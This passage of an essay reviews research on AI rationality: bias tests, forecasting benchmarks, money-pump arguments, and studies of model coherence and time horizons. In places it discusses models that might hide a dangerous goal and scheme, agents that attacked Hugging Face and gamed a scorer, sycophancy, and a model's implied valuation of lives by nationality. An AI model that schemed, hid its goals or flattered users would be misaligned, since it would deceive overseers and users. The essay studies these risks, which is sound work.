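A model may explain anchoring correctly and still let an anchor bias its own judgments. Kraishan's scenarios allow for this by measuring what a model chooses, regardless of whether it knows the rule.

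Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks somewhat like the slow, effortful thinking in Stanovich's model. If it works the same way, it should weaken biases. Kraishan compared models that reasoned first with the same or closely related models answering directly. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, was 0.03 higher with reasoning (95% confidence interval: 0.01 lower to 0.07 higher). Scores were mostly around 0.25 to 0.3, so any benefit from reasoning was probably tiny.

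But some of the models hardly reasoned. Kraishan asked for up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded how many each model used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 on average, roughly the length of a short paragraph, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. Also, none of the seven models was among the strongest by the time the study appeared.

The treatment of loss aversion is also puzzling. Kraishan counts any shift between the two versions as bias, on the grounds that they contain the same relevant information. Yet the paper also suggests that the models' answers on loss aversion match those of someone maximising expected value. Such a person would change their answer only if something relevant had changed. If the suggestion is right, the largest "bias" in the table is partly good judgement, and a model that reasoned better could score as more biased.

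The anchoring result is harder to explain away. A stray number pulled the models' estimates as strongly after the most reasoning Kraishan observed as after none. Kraishan then added a one-line instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. If a reminder of the number were enough to prevent anchoring, the drop should have been larger.

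### Answering "no" to both questions

Suppose somebody asks a model, "Should I report my colleague?" and the answer is no. In a new conversation, they ask, "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" and the answer is no again. At least one of these answers must be bad advice.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 people, reworded the dilemmas without changing the actions on offer. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so its advice depended partly on the wording, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

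The third study took real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models again showed both biases strongly, but the people didn't. The models included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, so current models may do better.

One objection to all such studies is that small changes to a prompt can change the result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld. Researchers can control for this by varying the prompt systematically, as *The Bias is in the Details* does, or by using logically equivalent wordings, as Cheung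 and colleagues did. The objection is a good reason not to give an exact size for a model's omission bias, but it doesn't excuse the model's judgement, because a good adviser's recommendation wouldn't depend on how the options were labelled.

Others object that human standards may not suit machines, or even humans. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that a heuristic that breaks the rules of logic can still work well in its usual setting. For example, a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be indicating how it compares with the alternatives. They also argue that removing a bias means choosing what to replace it with. If a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve to hit one instead, an engineer who removes its preference for inaction has taken a moral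 position.

This seems right about omission bias, since people can reasonably disagree about whether it is worse to act than to stand by. But it doesn't justify a model answering no to both questions about the colleague, because no moral view supports both answers. Testing a model for consistency therefore requires fewer assumptions about values than comparing its answers with people's. Testing its forecasts requires fewer still, because they can be checked against what happens.

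### A report card for economic choices

In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) tested 14 AI models of different sizes against economists' standards of good choice. They surveyed the economic literature on rational decisions, broke it down into a large set of small "elements", and recorded which elements depend on which others. They then built a set of test questions that scores a model on each element.

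Ada's bet, which cost 70 and paid 100 if a delivery arrived on time, shows why the dependencies are useful. To decide whether to take the bet, a model has to multiply the payout by the probability, subtract the price, and check whether the result is positive. It also has to ignore any money it has already lost on other bets. A model that decides wrongly may have failed at any of these steps, and scoring them separately would show which.

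The user supplies a rubric that weights each element and gets back a "report card" for the model. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the choice of weights can decide which of two models scores higher. Raman and colleagues leave that choice to the user. This is more sensible than a fixed formula for someone choosing a model for a particular job, but it means that no single score measures how rational a model is.

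*STEER-ME* (2025) extends the approach to microeconomics. But the 14 models in the original study are now too old to be good evidence about current ones. Newer evidence comes from forecasting, including some from people who bet real money on their AI systems' predictions.

### Questions with no answer yet

In most tests of judgement, the questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. Many articles explain the bat-and-ball puzzle, so a model that answers "5 cents" may only be repeating a published solution. The training data could also make a model look worse than it is. Dentella and colleagues argue that human biases show up in which words people use together, and that models pick up the biases from those patterns. Researchers can write new scenarios, but once they publish them, later models may be trained on them.

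Forecasting tests avoid the problem of memorised answers, because the events haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are made. Some are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices or economic statistics. Others are "market questions", taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The organisers compare the models' forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments.

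The models forecast poorly at first, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts. In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly better than always answering 50%. In the first results from ForecastBench, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the public had 0.121. The best models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

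By July 2026, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the test, could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Market questions matter more than dataset questions, where AI systems have an advantage because they can look up any number of records.

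Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main complaint is fair. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts to compare them with new systems, and it admits that this gets less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

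Good Judgment also suspects the systems of copying market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, used the market price as its benchmark. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did convincingly better. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

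The copying objection reduces what market questions can show about either side. Relying on a well-informed market is often rational, and a system that does so should satisfy anyone who only wants accurate forecasts. But doing so doesn't show that the system could judge an event nobody had bet on.

Good Judgment mentions a case where independence helped. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 100% chance of an interest-rate cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and that of an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a single event is very weak evidence. Going from 90% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.01 when the event happens, and Ada would have done well on that question too.

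### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a fairer contest. It gives the same questions to AI bots and to ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the Pros gave. Zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

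| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the right answer 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. The Pros' lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to luck. Individual Pros still do better than individual bots, though, and in the summer four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

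In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

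The Cup is a weaker test than the contest with the Pros, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. It also gives the most points to those who are closest to the truth for longest. Human forecasters who update often tend to do better, and a program can keep updating without getting bored. That advantage is useful in practice, but it comes more from persistence than from insight. Neither contest covers forecasts several years ahead, which matter to many institutions.

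Some developers also bet on their systems' forecasts. FutureSearch, whose AI looks for questions that the market appears to have mispriced, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the history of the prediction market Kalshi, and people near the top of such a list have probably been lucky as well as skilled. A steady 6% from a large portfolio may be better evidence of judgement once it has lasted for several years.

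Good forecasts don't automatically lead to good choices. To choose between two couriers, Ada needs to know how likely her parcel is to arrive on time if she uses each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions, around the end of 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. Experts consulted for the article thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person.

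Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. If customers mostly use the expensive courier for easy city deliveries, its parcels will usually arrive on time, but switching to it may not help a parcel going up a mountain. The decision depends on the effect of switching, which a record of who used which courier may not show.

### How sure are the models?

Ada's overconfidence alone adds 0.1225 to her Brier score. The best models' total scores in the first round of ForecastBench were about that high, and those totals also included a penalty for failing to tell likely events from unlikely ones. So the models were almost certainly better calibrated than Ada, even before the recent improvements.

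According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability, but people have these problems too.

*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were nearly level. Ada's record against Ben looks similar, so perhaps the Pros were slightly overconfident, and more so than the bots. But the bots were also relatively good at questions that ask for a number, and a few large wins on those could also have brought the averages close together.

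Bot makers advise one another to guard against overconfidence. They disagree about whether to "extremise", which means moving a forecast closer to 0 or 100%, for example from 80% to 90%. This helps if a system's forecasts are too close to 50% and hurts if they are already well calibrated or too extreme, so the right choice probably differs between systems.

How developers train a model after it has learned to predict text could also affect its calibration. Much of this further training rewards answers that people like, and people may like being told they are right. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* notes that early discussions suggested that sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, might result from rewarding approval over truth. If Ada tells a sycophantic model that she is 95% sure of a delivery, it may repeat her figure. Further training doesn't always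 make judgement worse. Hagendorff and colleagues saw biases fade between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but Kraishan cites work by Itzhak and colleagues (2024) in which training models to follow instructions introduced new biases.

### One trait or uneven skills?

In people, the case for a separate rationality trait depends on correlations. Burgoyne and colleagues found that scores on rationality tests still correlated with one another after controlling for general intelligence. To show the same for AI, researchers would have to give many models a wide range of tests and check whether, among models of similar general capability, those that resist one bias also tend to resist the others and forecast well.

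Kraishan's seven models are far too few for this. Even the 45 models in *The Bias is in the Details* would provide less evidence than 45 people, because models from the same developer share much of their training and so are likely to make the same mistakes.

The limited evidence points to uneven skills. In Kraishan's study, models responded to anchoring as people do but to framing in the opposite way, a pattern that a general lack of rationality wouldn't predict. In *The Bias is in the Details*, two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models, but Kraishan reports no similar gain on the other biases.

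GPT-5.1 appears in both kinds of research. Metaculus runs bots that all use the same prompt, and it compared eight pairs in which both bots ran the same model but one reasoned more. The bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair, and GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning did not reduce the same model's biases. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used very different amounts of reasoning, but more reasoning evidently helps with some kinds of judgement sooner than with others.

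Because of this unevenness, a high score in mathematics, programming or forecasting is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular decision. Someone who wants a model to set prices, for example, should test whether irrelevant numbers affect its estimates.

These tests barely measure whether a model uses good reasoning methods without being told to, which is also part of rationality. Metaculus's prompt tells the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. It reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly, then asks for a probability. This is mindware in Stanovich's sense, and the model doesn't have to remember to use it, because the prompt tells it to. Ada might also forecast quite well if someone gave her such a list before every delivery. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such list, and nobody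 asked them to estimate how likely the scorer was to check their methods.

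## Do AI systems pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable?

An AI system can forecast well and still achieve little if it works towards something today and against it tomorrow. Consistency is part of instrumental rationality, and the argument about dangerous AI relies on it, because only a system with fairly settled goals would keep gathering resources to serve them. The evidence on whether consistency grows with capability seems to conflict. Larger language models tend to make less consistent mistakes on hard questions than smaller ones do, but their stated preferences fit together better.

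### Paying to go round in a circle

The person in the earlier example prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Suppose she has a cup of tea, and a waiter offers to swap it for water for one coin. She prefers water, so she pays. For the same reason, she pays a second coin to swap the water for coffee and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She now has the tea she started with and three fewer coins, and the waiter can repeat the same offers.

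An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by paying for a series of swaps. Each swap gives it something it prefers, but the series returns it to the option it started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a man choosing between three academic jobs. Because none of the agent's options ranks highest, nobody can say which action would best satisfy its preferences.

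Someone who knows what the waiter is planning can escape. She sees that if she accepts the coffee she will go on to pay for tea, so she stops at the water. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, therefore describes a pump that works even on people who think ahead. The waiter announces all his offers at the start. She can pay him a coin to leave her alone with her tea. If she refuses, he will offer her coffee for it, free of charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer her water. She reasons backwards:

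- At the last offer she would take the water, because she prefers it to tea.
- Refusing the coffee therefore means getting water. She prefers coffee to water, so she would take the coffee.
- Refusing to pay therefore means getting coffee. She prefers tea to coffee, even tea that costs a coin, so she pays.

She could have kept her tea for nothing by refusing all three offers.

This shows that cyclic preferences can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. It doesn't show that the agent will ever meet such a waiter, and Bostrom made the same point about his bookmaker. It also doesn't show that consistent goals are good ones, since a machine that always prefers more paperclips to fewer has no cycle in its preferences.

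It is also hard to prove from someone's behavior alone that they have cyclic preferences. A customer who pays to go from tea to water to coffee and back may enjoy variety, in which case her second cup of tea isn't the same to her as the first. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. But applying that test requires deciding which differences it is reasonable to care about, which is again a question of substantive rationality.

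Some writers on AI conclude that any sufficiently advanced agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility. This requires more than avoiding cyclical preferences. For example, the agent must also be able to compare any two options. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, objects that money-pump arguments are not mathematical proofs, because they depend on assumptions that may be false.

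Suppose a woman can't say whether she would rather work in Rome or Paris, and a small pay rise in either city wouldn't settle it. She might swap a Rome job with the rise for a Paris job, then swap that for the Rome job without the rise, and end up worse off. She can prevent this, without ranking the two cities, by never accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. So an agent can avoid this kind of loss without having a score for every possible outcome, and even a very capable AI system might not have such scores.

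### Sixty entities in order of intelligence

Even if consistency is useful, intelligent agents may not be very consistent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their choices and errors fit one stable set of aims less closely. He points out that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet constantly sabotage themselves.

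He tested the idea by surveying 14 people he knew. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of those four, ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and everyone who did a ranking received the list in a random order.

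One group of raters judged the intelligence of living creatures, organisations and AI models, and another group judged their coherence. Within each of the three categories, entities rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. Raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and lists most of its weaknesses himself. It had only eleven raters, with similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence in different ways. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of planning. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic, because people understand less of what it does.

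The first group was also told to ignore how effectively each entity used its intelligence. This instruction resembles Stanovich's distinction between ability and rationality. The survey was therefore about something closer to cognitive ability than to skill at prediction and choice, and it would be unsurprising if raters thought some very able entities used their ability badly.

One of the lists included fictional characters. Sohl-Dickstein analysed them separately in case writers had given them unrealistic combinations of traits, but he couldn't interpret the results because some raters ranked the characters alongside real people, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence, presumably because they don't exist.

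A less coherent agent may still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an agent can achieve is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. A system with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently can use 8, while one with 100 units that applies only 30% coherently can use 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to his essay, recommends asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. That seems a better question for anyone worried about the damage a system could do, though influence probably depends partly on coherence.

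### The same mistake or a different one

The survey collected opinions about AI models, most of which are now obsolete models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured the behaviour of newer models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by asking them the same questions many times.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One system answers 3, 3, 3, 3 and another answers 3, −3, 3, −3. Their mean squared error is 9 in both cases, but the first system makes the same mistake every time and the second doesn't. The error splits into two parts:

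error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. (It needn't have a psychological cause, as anchoring does.) Variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their own average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
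| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

A system that reliably pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first row, while one that pursued no particular goal would be more like the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, three commercial models that reason before they answer. To compare sizes, they used Qwen3, a family of similar models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers very hard science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models had to fix 500 real software problems, and automated tests checked the results. The models also answered questions about safety, such as how they would feel about being disconnected.

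Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. The main measure for multiple-choice questions used logarithms instead of squares, but a version based on the Brier score gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

On all the main types of task, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

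This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it is already switching between two answers. When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger allowance makes models better at going back and correcting mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Compared with those of smaller models, their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 didn't show the rise in incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

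In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small models, ranging from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the larger models improved more at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 4, incoherence is 0.5. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and incoherence to 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.11. Averaging is easy with exam answers but often impossible with actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

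Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### How a better system can look more of a mess

Their measure has an odd property when a system can only pass or fail. If it passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is therefore

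*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*.

A system that always fails has an incoherence of 0, one that passes half the time has 0.5, and one that passes 90% of the time has 0.9. So when larger models look more incoherent on the hardest questions, it may be partly because they sometimes succeed where smaller models always fail. On easy questions, larger models may have mastered everything that smaller models got right only sometimes. Their remaining errors would then come mostly from questions they always get wrong, which would lower their incoherence.

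The rise in incoherence on questions that took models longer is harder to explain away. Models generally did worse on these questions, and if all questions that took equally long were alike, the lower pass rates would have meant less incoherence.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, makes a related objection with more extreme numbers. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is rarely far wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its small error is variance. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, counts as extremely coherent. This is a fair objection to treating incoherence as a measure of how chaotic a system is overall, since incoherence describes only the system's errors and doesn't reflect their size.

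The same essay criticizes the study for assuming that AI systems don't scheme. A system hiding a dangerous goal might answer test questions correctly until it had a chance to act on the goal, in which case its earlier results would contain no sign of the bias that mattered.

Hägele and colleagues raise a similar problem, since they think their tasks involved little difference between what the models had learned to aim for and what people wanted. If developers train a system towards the wrong goal, greater capability could make it pursue that goal very consistently by reducing its other errors. This is the case that worries Bostrom most, and the experiments are least informative about it.

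The attack on Hugging Face also shows that long tasks don't always end in random failure, since hundreds of agents worked towards much the same unwanted result. But they could read one another's messages, which may have helped them stay on course when a single agent would have struggled to.

### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences are consistent. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", then showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

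They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce these choices. Real choices are a little erratic, so the method gives each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it usually chose the third over the first, no set of averages could fit all three results, because its preferences would go round in a circle.

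The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, a random set of three outcomes produced a cycle less than 1% of the time. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce one 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

These preferences had some influence on answers to open questions. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still don't explain many of the answers.

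Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI models. Some of the values look alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet the same model may deny valuing people by nationality if asked directly. The researchers treat the pattern across many choices as better evidence of what the model values. But the mismatch could equally show that the model has no settled view and that its answer depends on the type of question.

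Tests by Oh and Demberg and by Cheung and colleagues also make the preferences look less stable, because new labels or wording could change a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which guards against a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. But a model that always answered "A" would then be scored as indifferent, although it had contradicted itself on every pair. In later experiments by Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4 switched its answer to a question about disconnection almost every time. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, so it doesn't show that such cases are typical.

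Preferences that are consistent at one moment can also reverse over time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between money now and more money later, GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. Suppose an agent values money in *t* months at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1*t*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth $470 and $455. After 12 months, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Like Parfit's man, who had the same problem with his dentist, the agent would need some way to bind itself in advance.

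### Why both results can be right

Mazeika and colleagues examined whether a model's answers to many different questions fit one ranking, while Hägele and colleagues examined whether a model repeats its mistakes when it is given the same question again. A system can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The choices of the model that prefers the first outcome to the second 84% of the time fit a set of utilities perfectly. If the first outcome is also the right answer to a test question, the model gets the question wrong 16% of the time. Incoherence on a question with two answers equals the pass rate, so the model's incoherence is 0.84. The same behaviour therefore counts as evidence of a coherent value system in one study and of incoherence in the other.

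The two studies also gave the models tasks of very different lengths. Answering "A" or "B" leaves little opportunity to stray from a goal, whereas fixing software takes many steps, and a small mistake early on can affect all the later ones. A model might therefore have fairly steady preferences and still be bad at acting on them during a task that takes hours.

The second ability matters at least as much as the first to the argument about dangerous AI. A system that sought power but lost track of its plan within hours would not be much of a threat unless it could do serious harm in that time. Neither study tested whether a system pursues a goal of its own over a long period. Mazeika and colleagues mostly recorded models' stated preferences, and the goals in Hägele and colleagues' tasks came from the researchers.

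### Half the time or four times in five

METR's time horizons give some idea of how long AI agents can keep working successfully. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. The 50% horizon is closer to what a model can do at its best, while the 80% horizon is closer to what someone can rely on it to do.

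METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Suppose this model failed randomly at a steady rate, so that every 320 minutes of work halved its chance of success. Its 80% horizon would be 320 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 103 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be less than five minutes. A real model may also fail some short tasks because it lacks a particular skill, which would widen the gap between these horizons. So a model that can sometimes do five hours of skilled work may be unsafe to leave alone with a much shorter task if a mistake would be serious.

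METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new results, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has few tasks that the latest models can't do. The tasks also come from a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that the original ones all involved software engineering or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

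A time horizon also doesn't measure whether a model fails at the same tasks each time. Suppose two models each complete half of all five-hour tasks. One always succeeds at the same half and fails at the rest, so its incoherence is 0. The other has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its incoherence is 0.5. The first model is useful to someone who knows which tasks it can do. Someone who can recognise a good result can use the second by trying again after a bad one, since at least one of three attempts at a task would succeed 87.5% of the time.
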